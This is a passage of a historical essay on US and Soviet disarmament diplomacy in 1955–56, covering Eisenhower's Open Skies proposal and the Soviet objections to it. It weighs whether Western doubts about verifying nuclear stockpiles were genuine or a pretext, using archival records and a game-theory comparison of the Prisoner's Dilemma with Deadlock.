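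Lodge also wanted answers to the questions that the United States had postponed by reserving its earlier positions. Other governments would keep asking whether it favoured prohibiting nuclear weapons, "even as an ultimate objective". Stassen's latest volume did not seem to contain an answer, and it was also unclear about reducing nuclear stockpiles. For conventional forces, Lodge suggested a census, a freeze, or regional or token reductions. He was taken aback by an estimate that inspection might need 20,000 to 30,000 ground observers, because some delegations had praised Open Skies for being less intrusive than earlier schemes.

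Over dinner on 30 December, Stassen told Dulles that his group now believed any substantial disarmament would be against American interests. He said the best goal was to stabilize forces at about their present level, because the Soviet Union could rearm faster after deep cuts. According to the State Department record, Dulles answered that in that case the government could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament". Stassen's concern about rearmament applied to conventional forces as much as to bombs, so better accounting for fissile material would not have removed it.

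The Council considered Stassen's new recommendations on 26 January 1956, along with written comments from Dulles and the Joint Chiefs (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956)). When the Subcommittee met again that spring, the United States offered limits on conventional forces, as Lodge had wanted, but changed its earlier offer. The Western powers now proposed a first-stage limit of 2.5 million troops for each of the three largest countries. Andrei Gromyko accused them of retreating from the 1.5 million that Moscow had accepted. According to the United Nations record, the British delegate replied that the Western powers had never rejected the lower figure and were ready to negotiate a final one for the later stages.

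## Open Skies and the turn to preventing surprise attack, July to December 1955

Eisenhower explained the new American approach to inspection to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, over lunch in Geneva on 20 July 1955, the third day of the summit. He knew Zhukov from occupied Berlin. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955), Eisenhower said that if the United States hid 500 atomic bombs, "no inspector could find them", and that the Soviet Union could do the same. But he said neither country could hide its airfields, long-range bombers or guided missile factories. He asked whether they could look forward to inspection of that kind, and Zhukov said he was sure they could.

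Eisenhower gave no basis for the figure of 500, which was a hundred times what UN advisers in 1946 had called the smallest significant violation, but his argument did not depend on the exact number. Inspectors who could not find hidden bombs might still see whether anyone was preparing to use them. A large nuclear attack in 1955 required bombers, which needed long runways, fuel and ground crews. If the other side noticed the preparations in time, it could launch its own bombers, and the attacker would lose much of the advantage of striking first.

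### The Killian panel

Officials in Washington had been studying surprise attack since the winter. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Technological Capabilities Panel, a group of scientists that reported to Eisenhower on 14 February 1955. Killian briefed the National Security Council on 17 March, two days before Harold Stassen took over disarmament policy.

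The panel was concerned about the safety of the Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force, and about whether a warning would reach officials in time for them to act. The Office of the Historian's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* shows that the panel also told the intelligence agencies to find better ways of discovering "hoaxes". An attacker that expected to be watched would presumably try to make its preparations look routine.

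The panel's report also included a timetable for changes in the military balance. When the Council discussed the report on 4 August, Stassen said that his disarmament work followed its own ten-year timetable, and that the second five years were the period to avoid. He said the panel assumed that Soviet leaders would be more willing to negotiate while they knew they were weaker. A speaker for the panel warned that one period in its timetable might end in late 1958 instead of 1960, because the Soviet Union was getting better at delivering its weapons (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955)). This gave Stassen a reason to hurry that was unrelated to old plutonium records.

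In the same discussion, the panel said it did not expect missiles to replace manned bombers, since a missile could be used only once, carried a smaller warhead and was less accurate. Bombers would therefore remain worth watching for some years. But the panel also worried about hostile ships approaching the American coast, and aerial photography of Soviet air bases would not detect a bomb in the hold of a merchant ship.

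### Where the offer came from

Stassen's report of 26 May had already given aircraft and photography an important part in inspection, according to an American government chronology in the document archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. Open Skies began as a separate proposal from another presidential assistant, Nelson Rockefeller. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how Rockefeller gathered 11 specialists at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, that June. They spent six days looking for communist weaknesses that the United States could exploit at the summit. One of their suggestions was a convention allowing aircraft of any nationality to fly over any country for peaceful purposes.

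The group also called for mutual inspection of military installations. Rockefeller, Stassen, Admiral Radford and others discussed both ideas in Paris and recommended them to Eisenhower by telegram on 19 July, according to the U.S. State Department editors. The president's advisers agreed to keep the plan secret from the British, the French and most of their own delegation.

Eisenhower mentioned mutual overflights to the British leaders at breakfast on 20 July, saying that the United States would lose nothing by them because the Soviet Union already knew where American installations were. At lunch he asked Zhukov about inspection without mentioning aircraft. McDonnell suspects that Eisenhower was manoeuvring to get Soviet approval for an idea that Moscow would then have to reject in public, though he concedes that Eisenhower never explained himself. McDonnell also calls Zhukov's later opposition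 a reversal, which seems too strong, since Zhukov had approved the inspection of large installations but nobody had asked him about overflights.

### The offer of 21 July

The next afternoon Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, told the other leaders that American scientists had found no inspection method "which would make certain of the elimination of nuclear weapons". As far as he knew, no other country had found one either. He thought many earlier disarmament proposals were "more sweeping than can be insured by effective inspection".

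He then proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a blueprint of their military establishments, "from beginning to end". Each would also let the other fly over its territory, take "all the pictures you choose" and study them at home.

With the blueprints, photo analysts would know what to expect. An airfield missing from the blueprints would be evidence of concealment, and an unusual number of bombers at a listed base might be a warning of attack. Nobody would have to count the bombs in the storage bunkers. The weak point was delay, because the bombers might have left by the time crews had flown the film home and analysts had developed and read it. Hangars and cloud would also hide aircraft from the cameras. Eisenhower did not say how often the reconnaissance aircraft would fly, although the value of the warning depended on it.

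Eisenhower called the exchange only a beginning. Once an inspection system had proved itself, the United States would reduce its arms "to the extent that the system will provide assured results". Under this rule, governments could cut whatever arms inspectors could check, but eliminating nuclear weapons would have to wait for a method of verifying it, which Eisenhower had just said did not exist.

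Dulles reported that the proposal surprised the British and French but that they seemed to receive it well (Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*). Both had brought their own plans. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested joint inspection of the forces on either side of the line dividing Europe. Edgar Faure, the French premier, wanted governments to publish their force levels and military budgets, which inspectors would check.

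Bulganin repeated the Soviet Union's May proposal for ground control posts. He also suggested that the four powers promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

Ground posts and aircraft would have given different kinds of warning. An observer at a railway junction could watch it day and night, in any weather, and look inside a wagon if the rules allowed, but he would learn nothing about a base 50 kilometres away. Aircrew could find that base but would see it only briefly. The posts also suited the Soviet government better because they would be at agreed places, whereas the flights would let American officers map the whole country.

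### The Soviet objections

Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, spoke with Eisenhower at the buffet that evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955) records his reaction to the proposal as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the exchange would only help both intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. He said it would not reduce armaments and might even allow them to grow. Eisenhower told Zhukov that during the war he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

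Aerial photographs of bombers parked at their base can show that no attack is coming, but they can also be used to choose bombing targets, and the Soviet fear of this was reasonable. At the Council meeting of 4 August, while discussing a war game about the first 30 days of a war, Eisenhower agreed that the United States should knock out the Soviet bomber force first. McDonnell concludes that American planners would have used photographs from Open Skies to choose nuclear targets.

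The Soviet Union also had much less left to learn from aerial photography than the United States did. Soviet officials could buy aerial photographs of American cities over the counter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities* describes two of them buying 15 pictures of Minneapolis and St Paul in October 1953, and three others ordering 80 dollars' worth of pictures of the Los Angeles area the following May. American pilots mostly had to photograph the Soviet Union at a slant from outside its borders.

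This imbalance supports both sides of the argument. Moscow would have given up more secrets than it gained, as Eisenhower had noticed. But the Soviet Union already drew some reassurance from American openness, and the United States was asking for the same in return. The effect on Soviet security would have depended on what the photographs showed and what Washington did with them. If they had shown fewer Soviet bombers than American officers feared, they might have weakened the case for building more American ones.

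### Putting aircraft and ground posts together

On 30 August, the second day of the new Subcommittee session, the American delegation presented an outline plan for carrying out Eisenhower's aerial proposal, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The United States had little incentive to drop the subject. According to the Office of the Historian, Lodge had told Stassen earlier that month that the proposal had won the United States a "position of unprecedented advantage".

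Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September that he doubted the plan would lead to any reduction in arms. He also pointed out that it covered only two countries. American bases in Europe and Asia would not have been inspected, nor would the forces of America's allies.

The United States then changed its offer twice in a week. On 7 October it proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, which would include its overseas bases. On 11 October Eisenhower, still under doctors' orders, wrote to Bulganin that he would accept the Soviet ground teams alongside the flights. He promised a fuller reply later, but said he was encouraged that Bulganin was considering the plan so fully (Eisenhower (1955), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*).

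Each method could cover some of the other's gaps. Aircraft might spot an army using side roads to avoid the observers at railway junctions, and a ground team could still count take-offs from an airfield hidden by cloud. The two governments might have settled on such a combination, since each had now proposed half of it. But Eisenhower later made clear that he had accepted the Soviet proposal for ground teams only on the assumption that Moscow would also accept aerial inspection and the exchange of military information.

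Eisenhower gave his full answer on 1 March 1956 in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1956). He was confident that aerial and ground inspection together would lead to a reduction in armaments, because they would lessen the danger of surprise attack and so ease tension. He also said the agreed system should cover both countries' forces abroad. His answer on reductions was weaker. He wrote that it might be difficult to agree on general troop cuts at that time, and that both powers would keep very large forces and stocks of nuclear weapons in the early phases. Khrushchev had complained in July that the plan would leave armaments as they were, and it would have done so for an unstated number of years.

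### Molotov accepts aerial photography at the end

The four foreign ministers met in Geneva from 27 October to 16 November 1955 to follow up the summit. On 10 November Vyacheslav Molotov gave the fullest Soviet criticism of Open Skies. He said his government would judge any plan by whether it stopped the arms race and reduced the danger of war, and that Eisenhower's did neither. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, he also objected to the plan's enormous cost and said that the photographs could help a foreign state prepare a surprise attack.

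Two of his other complaints were out of date. He said the plan left out American bases and allies, although the United States had offered a month earlier to extend it to them. He also said it could not guarantee against surprise attack without ground posts, which Eisenhower had already accepted.

Molotov's one concession was that the Soviet Union would look favourably on aerial photography as one form of control at the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. Dulles told Eisenhower that this was some progress, because Moscow had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms.

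The timing made the concession nearly useless to Washington, which wanted the flights as protection while both sides still had large bomber forces. By the concluding stage, most of those forces would be gone. The Soviet Union had a reason for its order, since a map of its airfields would be much less dangerous in the hands of a country that no longer had the bombers to attack them. The two governments had argued in 1946 over whether control or disarmament should come first, and they were now having the same argument about aerial photography.

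### The General Assembly, December 1955

The argument moved to the General Assembly's First Committee, where every member state could speak. On 8 December, Mates of Yugoslavia made the most careful case against letting the problem of hidden stocks stop disarmament. He proposed that an international panel of experts study how to detect nuclear stockpiles, but did not want governments to blame scientists. He said the stakes were too high to accept "the plea of helplessness" (United Nations verbatim record).

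Mates argued against waiting until countries trusted each other enough to overlook the technical doubt. He thought a world full of weapons was unlikely ever to reach such trust, and that if it did, hardly anyone would need to worry about armaments any more. This is a good argument against waiting for complete trust, but it does not show how much doubt a government should accept in the meantime, which was what the Americans and Russians disagreed about.

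He did not oppose Open Skies, but he thought the problem was its context, because one side wanted inspection against surprise attack first and the other would not accept any measure without reductions. He considered both positions valid and hoped the Subcommittee would combine them. He also supported two Indian ideas, an end to nuclear test explosions and a truce in armaments while governments negotiated.

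The next speaker, Azkoul of Lebanon, took nearly the opposite view. He argued that a country may arm because it is afraid, so its weapons create mistrust only if others already suspect its intentions. He concluded that the way to stop the arms race was to settle the conflicts behind the mistrust. This resembled the political half of the Soviet proposal of May, although Azkoul blamed ideologies of domination and expansion.

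India kept the elimination of nuclear weapons on the agenda by amending the Western draft resolution. According to the United Nations summary record, the sponsors accepted wording on 12 December that directed the Subcommittee to continue seeking a comprehensive disarmament plan in line with the goals of the unanimous 1954 resolution.

The Assembly's resolution of 16 December gave priority equally to confidence-building measures, such as Eisenhower's flights and Bulganin's ground posts, and to "all such measures of adequately safeguarded disarmament as are now feasible", in the words of the ICAAD chronology. According to the American account, eliminating nuclear weapons was not feasible, so it remained a goal of the United Nations while the Subcommittee worked on other things. Another United Nations record shows that a delegate later told the First Committee that the 1955 summit had been the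 "watershed" between comprehensive plans and what followed.

### What became of aerial inspection

Bulganin declined the aerial plan again on 1 February 1956. Later that year, according to a NATO paper published by the Bulgarian Foreign Ministry, the Soviet government said it was prepared to consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. In central Europe, this band would have run roughly from western France to the Soviet border, covering much of Western Europe but little of the Soviet Union. However, the Soviet government was no longer insisting that photography wait until the end of disarmament.

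By then the United States was photographing the Soviet Union without permission. Members of Killian's panel had urged Eisenhower to build the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It first flew in August 1955, within weeks of the Geneva offer, and began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956. The flights ended after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 in May 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite. Satellites could photograph airfields and missile sites without the consent that Eisenhower had sought, but neither they nor the U-2 could detect a hidden plutonium core.

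In 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea of agreed flights. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it came into force on 1 January 2002. It allows unarmed aircraft to fly over a member's entire territory, within annual quotas, with cameras sharp enough to show whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck. Any member can buy copies of the pictures, so countries without satellites benefit too. The United States flew its first treaty mission over Russia in December 2002.

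The United States and Russia later accused each other of breaking the rules of the Open Skies treaty. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021. The remaining 32 members can still fly over one another, but not over the United States or Russia, the two countries covered by Eisenhower's original proposal.

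## Were the Western doubts genuine or a pretext?

When Eisenhower offered Open Skies at Geneva, he told the other leaders that no known method of inspection could make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Historians still disagree about whether his government retreated from disarmament for that reason or used it as an excuse. The arithmetic of past production suggests that the problem was real, but his government may still have made the decision on other grounds.

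If the doubts were a pretext, one would expect officials to have raised them when they needed an excuse, after Moscow had accepted Western terms. One would also expect officials to have applied them to matters that hidden bombs did not affect, and to have had private objections to disarmament that perfect inspection would not have removed. If the doubts were sincere, one would expect officials to have voiced them in secret before there was any offer they might want to escape, and people who wanted disarmament to have shared them. Evidence of both kinds survives, some of it from the same meeting.

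### What Defense officials said in private

At the Washington meeting of 4 January 1955, seven weeks before the London talks began, Robert Bowie of the State Department said he took a paper from the rival Defense Department to mean that American security did not allow the country "to have any disarmament for the foreseeable future", according to the Office of the Historian. Robert Anderson, the deputy secretary of defence, restated this view more gently, saying that everyone would like true disarmament but that his department would not accept a scheme without evasion-proof controls.

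He then gave reasons that had little to do with evasion. American industry could switch quickly to making arms, he said, but would lose this ability if the country disarmed and kept its word. He also said that a totalitarian state could rearm faster. General Loper added that Soviet leaders would have to change their whole outlook before they accepted adequate controls, and that they could show such a change more easily in other ways, such as through a treaty restoring Austria's independence, agreement on a unified Germany or support for free trade. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, thought a disarmament agreement would fail unless governments first removed the causes of war.

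Better accounting for plutonium would not have answered any of these objections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been just as negative the year before. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (1954), they repeated their view, based on past Soviet conduct and the international situation, that any agreement they could realistically expect with the Soviet Union would be to the "serious disadvantage" of American security.

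Gerard Smith advised the State Department on atomic energy and later led the American delegation in the first strategic arms talks with Moscow. Late in the January meeting, he asked whether the committee supported an idea in Loper's paper, that the detailed American plan should be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union". Wilson said he "would not buy such an approach" and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Dulles assumed that everyone was sincerely looking for an effective plan, and said that if he was wrong the question would have to go to the president. Strauss, Wilson and Loper agreed that the effort should be honest.

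This rejection of an insincere plan is some evidence of good faith, because the meeting was secret and nobody had a public audience to impress. But Dulles had just given Loper a choice between agreeing and taking the matter to Eisenhower. Loper's concession was also limited. He said the military services still thought no disarmament plan would serve American interests without a basic change in Soviet intentions, but that this did not justify an unfair proposal.

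Events soon partly tested Loper's position. On 15 May 1955, five days after its disarmament offer, the Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty, which Loper had listed as a sign of good intent. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a dissertation on how American officials judged Soviet offers, quotes the Joint Chiefs' assessment from a month later. They conceded that Soviet tactics appeared "temporarily to have undergone change" but saw no evidence of new objectives. One treaty was hardly the change of outlook Loper had asked for, so the Chiefs did not contradict him. Still, it is hard to think of a Soviet act that summer that would have satisfied them.

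### Doubts older than the offer

The dates suggest that the doubts were genuine. Dean Acheson had asked the Atomic Energy Commission about hidden stocks in 1950, while his government was still backing the UN control plan. Washington was under some pressure by January 1955, because Moscow had accepted the Anglo-French memorandum as a basis for talks, but the much larger Soviet concessions did not come until May. An excuse invented to escape those concessions would not have appeared in secret American papers five years earlier.

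Eisenhower's own remarks are even better evidence that the doubts were genuine, because he wanted a system for abolishing nuclear weapons that he thought was impossible. According to the Office of the Historian, he told the National Security Council on 10 February that he no longer believed in a foolproof system, but would accept one "right this minute" if he did.

Eisenhower's reasons for wanting abolition were largely strategic. He told the Council that before nuclear weapons, American industry had been so superior that the country could be reasonably sure no enemy would destroy it. Dulles had similarly explained in January that, with its factories safe from nuclear attack, the United States could deter a general war or outproduce its enemy in one. Verified abolition would therefore have restored an American advantage, so Eisenhower had no obvious motive for exaggerating the obstacles to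 it.

On that occasion he doubted that any system could abolish the weapons and "see that they remained abolished". He added that talk of disarmament reminded him of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms trusting Roman promises and were attacked at once. He did not mention old plutonium, and his doubt also covers the danger that a country might build new weapons. But at lunch in Geneva that July he told Marshal Zhukov that inspectors could not find hidden bombs, so he evidently held the narrower belief as well.

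The Soviet text of 10 May, which warned of secret weapons manufacture "beyond the reach of international control", supports the Western doubts less than independent confirmation would, because the admission also suited Moscow. If inspection could not succeed, the Soviet Union had a respectable reason to keep foreigners out of its factories. Each government drew the conclusion it liked from the same difficulty, the Americans that they should keep their bombs and the Russians that they should postpone intrusive inspection. But the admission also weakened the old Soviet demand for a simple ban, and governments seldom damage their own position by making a point they think is false.

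### The timing and breadth of the reservation

A critic can answer that the technical doubt existed for years without changing American policy, and that the policy changed only after Moscow agreed. Stassen advised dropping elimination 16 days after the Soviet offer, and the United States reserved its positions that September. The timing is the most suspicious part of the chronology, but the American government had begun to loosen its commitments before the offer. At the February meeting George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, said that all the United States could do for the moment was avoid freezing its position. Lodge assured him that the delegation in London would not have to reveal its intentions.

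The American delegates therefore spent the spring discussing terms that their own government had not settled. Dulles told the Council on 19 May that the Soviets had gone a long way to meet Britain and France without realizing there was "a very wide gap" between those countries and the United States. According to Bowen, even Eisenhower did not know what the gap was, and Stassen had to explain it. On this evidence, Moscow had mostly accepted an allied position that Washington had allowed to stand without fully sharing it. Washington was not candid in doing so, but that is different from inventing a technical problem to escape a firm offer.

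The breadth of the reservation is harder to excuse, since hidden plutonium had no bearing on the troop ceilings. Lodge's argument that the ceilings belonged to a larger package explains why Washington might revise the numbers, but not why Western leaders at Geneva ignored the package. Clemens and Griffiths found that the leaders did not mention the positions they had argued for in the spring, and replied to the revised Soviet proposal only by calling fixed control posts insufficient. When Stassen announced the reservation in September, he and the other Western delegates called for more research into the control difficulties that Moscow had itself described, which could have justified delaying limits on nuclear weapons but hardly limits on troops.

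By December even Stassen, the official in charge of disarmament, shared Anderson's worry that the Soviet Union could rearm faster.

### A lost chance, or clauses written to be refused?

Philip Noel-Baker, the Labour politician who had questioned Selwyn Lloyd about verification in 1954, gave the most influential account of the talks as a lost opportunity. In *The Arms Race* (1958) he used the Subcommittee's verbatim records to show how hard Western delegates had pressed for terms that their governments dropped once Moscow accepted them. The records support him on the ceilings and the timetable but are less useful on motive, since a delegate who praised a proposal in London might not have known what Stassen was writing in Washington.

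John Spanier and Joseph Nogee were more cynical about both sides. In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), they argued that each power filled its proposals with attractive items but included at least one "joker" that the other could not accept. When the other side refused, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament. The Soviet demand to close all foreign bases within two years fits this description, as does Eisenhower's Open Skies plan. Citing later work, Bowen writes that Dulles warmed to the plan after seeing the public reaction, and recognized that Moscow would probably reject it.

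Spanier and Nogee worked from public proposals, long before officials released the minutes in which Smith asked about a "most unacceptable" plan. Those minutes show that someone in Washington had suggested the tactic Spanier and Nogee described, and that the defence secretary rejected it. To call a clause a joker, a historian needs evidence that the proposer wanted it refused, not just that the other side refused it. Western governments insisted on access to undeclared sites partly because they could not have searched for hidden material without it.

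Alva Myrdal, who had represented Sweden in disarmament talks, made a similar charge in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She thought the superpowers shared an unspoken interest in continuing to arm, and that each attached conditions to its proposals that it knew the other would reject. She too considered the mid-1950s a missed chance. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because disarmament had little chance if neither power wanted it.

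David Tal's *The American Nuclear Disarmament Dilemma* (2008) is part of the later archival work that casts doubt on whether the sides were ever close. Lawrence Kaplan's 2018 biography of Stassen covers the quarrels inside Washington. Its chapter *The Illusion of Progress, 1956* describes the package that Stassen produced in January 1956. Stassen called it a compromise, but Dulles and the Joint Chiefs saw no compromise in it. Dulles objected that it would not be enough to keep American leadership of the free world or the support of world opinion. Weeks earlier, he had complained that the government could not go on pretending to favour reductions. Dulles was hostile to Stassen, but not simply hostile to disarmament. His more consistent worry was that other countries would think the United States opposed disarmament.

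### Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock

In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) gives the sharpest statement of the view that the Western doubts were a pretext. He argued that little of substance still separated the two sides by May 1955, but that declassified papers show the United States did not want a treaty. He used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, to frame this argument.

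The Prisoner's Dilemma is the game scholars use most often to explain arms races, according to a reading from the Basel Peace Office. Each of two states can arm or disarm. In the table, 4 is the best result for a state and 1 the worst.

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The state arms and its rival disarms | 4 | 4 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| The state disarms and its rival arms | 1 | 1 |

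In a single round of either game, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. Arming yields 4 if the rival disarms and avoids the payoff of 1 if the rival arms. So both states arm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each then gets 2, when both could have had 3 by disarming. In Deadlock, each gets 3, which is more than they would get if both disarmed.

The difference matters most when the game repeats. A strategy called Tit-for-Tat begins by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that keeps disarming against Tit-for-Tat scores 30 points over ten rounds. A state that always arms scores 22, with 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine. The prospect of retaliation makes restraint worthwhile. In Deadlock, ten rounds of mutual disarmament bring only 20 points, compared with 30 for mutual arming, so Tit-for-Tat gives a state no reason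 to disarm. One state with Deadlock preferences is enough to prevent agreement, even if its rival has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. According to Evangelista, this is why Soviet concessions achieved so little.

The games also show how hidden stocks bear on the question of motive. Suppose that a state expects its rival to hide weapons with probability p. If the state disarms in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can expect

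3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p.

Disarming is better than an arms race, which yields 2, only if p is below one half. The numbers are ranks, so the exact threshold means little, but a state with these preferences may refuse to disarm because inspectors cannot find old plutonium, and may accept if they can. In Deadlock, an arms race yields 3 and disarming yields at most 2, even with perfect inspection, so inspection does not affect the decision and any complaint about it is a pretext.

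A refusal looks the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Deadlock, so telling them apart requires knowing what a government would have done if inspectors could have found everything. Eisenhower's answer to that question, in February 1955, fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Joint Chiefs' papers fit Deadlock much better. According to Bowen, their chairman, Admiral Radford, regarded a continued arms race as the least risky course as long as Soviet intentions had not clearly changed. Students of game theory associate Deadlock with states that want to remain strong military powers, according to a survey on the website E-International Relations. Radford feared that by the late 1950s the Soviet Union would be strong enough that it no longer feared a general war. Some of the intelligence behind his fear was badly wrong. A May 1955 estimate put the Soviet heavy bomber force at about 700 by 1959, a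 figure that analysts later cut sharply.

Evangelista relied on military papers from June 1955, including a memorandum from Wilson to the president dated 28 June. Officials refused to declassify passages of it in 1982 and released the whole text only in July 1989, at Evangelista's request. These papers are good evidence of what the Defense Department wanted, but they are less conclusive about US policy as a whole, because the president overruled the Chiefs on other matters and was more hopeful than they were about negotiating.

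Evangelista saw this difficulty. He argues in part that theories of cooperation go wrong by treating a state as a single player, and that scholars should look at how coalitions inside a government shape its bargaining. But once the government is seen as a coalition, "Deadlock" no longer describes it very well, only one faction and perhaps the outcome of the internal struggle. Jervis makes a related criticism in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, that the whole approach takes preferences as given. Historians disagree about what those preferences were in 1955.

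The claim that a treaty was close is also somewhat overstated. In May the two sides agreed on ceilings and timing, but not on when inspectors would arrive, where they could go or who would decide that a stage was complete. If Western leaders cared mainly about cheating, these unsettled terms were the most important ones.

### What Moscow wanted

A Soviet leader had good reasons to make the 10 May offer whether or not he expected anyone to accept it. West Germany had joined NATO days earlier and was about to build an army. At Geneva in July, Bulganin added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the forces of countries other than the great powers. NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000, so the limit would have cut the planned force by at least 60 per cent. Clemens and Griffiths call the provision obviously directed against that plan. It was about as unacceptable to the West as anything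 in Loper's paper could have been to Moscow.

In the United States, The New Republic's *When the Big Four Meet* expected the Kremlin to go further and offer Germany the neutrality it had just granted Austria. Such an offer would have been very hard for the West to answer, because West German leaders had joined NATO on the understanding that the alliance would help reunify their country. Disarmament talks gave Moscow another way to put pressure on the West over Germany.

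The military balance gave the United States further reasons to reject the proposal. The Americans had perhaps ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and abolition would have erased that lead. The Soviet Union would have had to cut more soldiers than any Western country. This was a real sacrifice, and Bowen takes it as a sign that the offer was sincere. But the proposal would also have sent American troops home from overseas bases, while a Soviet army of 1.5 million remained close to Western Europe.

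Nikita Khrushchev, who was becoming the dominant Soviet leader, explained the offer to his party's Central Committee on 12 July. He said the old demand that everyone cut by a third had made the Soviet Union look like an opponent of disarmament, and the new proposal would "knock all of the trumps out of the hands of the imperialists". He admitted a propaganda motive as frankly as anyone in the American files. But he saw no conflict between winning the argument and getting the reductions. In the same passage he said that the Soviet Union must obtain cuts to an appropriate level. Bowen adds that Khrushchev thought nuclear weapons had made large armies unnecessary and wanted the money for the civilian economy.

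British officials also explained the new Soviet policy by a mix of causes. Swann (1994), in *British Attitudes towards the Soviet Union, 1951-1956*, lists these as including West German rearmament, the cost of arms and of supporting allies, and thermonuclear weapons, which the officials considered most important. American leaders put more emphasis on the cost. Dulles argued that economic strain had forced the Soviets to bargain, and saw this as a reason to keep up the pressure. Charles Bohlen, his ambassador in Moscow, disagreed and thought the Soviet government could afford an arms race without serious danger to itself.

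Bowen concludes that the offer was sincere and that Washington misjudged it. In his account, Eisenhower was open to the offer until Dulles and Radford persuaded him it was a manoeuvre. This differs from Evangelista's view more than it may seem, because if Bowen is right, Eisenhower might have wanted an agreement but set the risk of cheating too high, which would be a tragedy of the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, Bowen overstates the offer when he writes that Moscow accepted freedom of inspection, since it accepted inspection only of the sites that governments agreed to list.

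Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) were more cautious in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*. They thought that fear of nuclear war may have made disarmament seem sensible to Soviet leaders. But a conciliatory line would also have relaxed tension without any treaty, so it could have been purely a tactic, "with no real intention of accepting significant international inspection". They saw no way to tell from public policy alone how much each motive mattered. Khrushchev's speech to the Central Committee has since shown that both were present, but not which would have prevailed if the West had accepted his terms and then asked to inspect a vault the Soviets had not listed.

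### A true finding that suited its audience

Neither reading fits everyone in Washington. In January, for example, Lewis Strauss gave his technical judgement that elimination could never be assured, and moments later recommended his agency's plan partly because a Soviet refusal would put on Moscow "the onus for failing to make progress". He could believe the judgement and also see its tactical value, and nothing in the minutes suggests that he felt any tension between them.

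The finding that fissile stockpiles could not be fully accounted for probably affected Eisenhower's decision more than the Joint Chiefs'. The Chiefs had opposed any likely agreement in 1954 for other reasons, and would probably have continued to do so even if inspectors could have accounted for all the material. Dulles doubted in January that the United States could agree on disarmament with a powerful country it did not trust, but thought it had to keep trying because allies and world opinion demanded it. Eisenhower had been willing to abolish nuclear weapons even without conventional cuts, and he had the authority to overrule the Chiefs. Because he believed that abolition could not be verified, a nuclear agreement lost its most important potential supporter. If this is right, the doubt was genuine in the person whose decision mattered most, but it also gave officials with other objections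 an argument he already accepted.

The convenience of the finding may explain why nobody examined it more closely. A government that badly wanted an agreement would have asked how many bombs the error could hide and whether it could tolerate that number. Nobody asked either question in January or on 26 May, according to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, although the Oppenheimer Panel's experts had offered a rough figure for the error three years before. A less suspicious explanation is that officials thought no number of hidden bombs would be tolerable under complete elimination, so the size of the error did not matter to them.

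Some kinds of evidence could still help show whether the Western doubts were genuine. A paper in which the Joint Chiefs accepted or rejected disarmament under perfect inspection would show whether their concern about cheating was real. So would an official estimate from 1955 of how many hidden bombs the United States could tolerate, especially if someone had used it to argue for or against a treaty. Part of a comment by Eisenhower at the Council meeting of 30 June 1955 was still classified when Evangelista wrote. On the Soviet side, the most useful document would be the delegation's private instructions on inspection. If they allowed Gromyko to concede access to undeclared sites in return for Western agreement, the West missed a bigger opportunity than it realized. If they forbade this concession, the talks would probably have failed over inspection even if the US government had been willing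 to agree.

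## Stopping future production while leaving existing stocks, 1956 to 1957

The cut-off was a proposed ban on making more fissile material for weapons. States would keep their existing bombs, at least at first. The reasoning was that inspectors could measure what a state's plants made from then on, even though they could not reconstruct everything it had made in the past. In January 1955 Robert Bowie suggested studying a cut-off, and two years later it was the main American proposal on nuclear weapons.

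### From Eisenhower's letter to the United Nations

Eisenhower offered the cut-off to Moscow in his letter to Bulganin of 1 March 1956. He wrote that once air and ground inspection was working satisfactorily, the United States would help arrange for all countries to stop adding newly made fissile material to their weapon stocks. He suggested combining this with his 1953 plan for governments to donate material to an international agency. The cut-off would ensure that donations reduced weapon stocks, which the earlier plan did not, because a country that had stopped producing material could not replace what it gave up.

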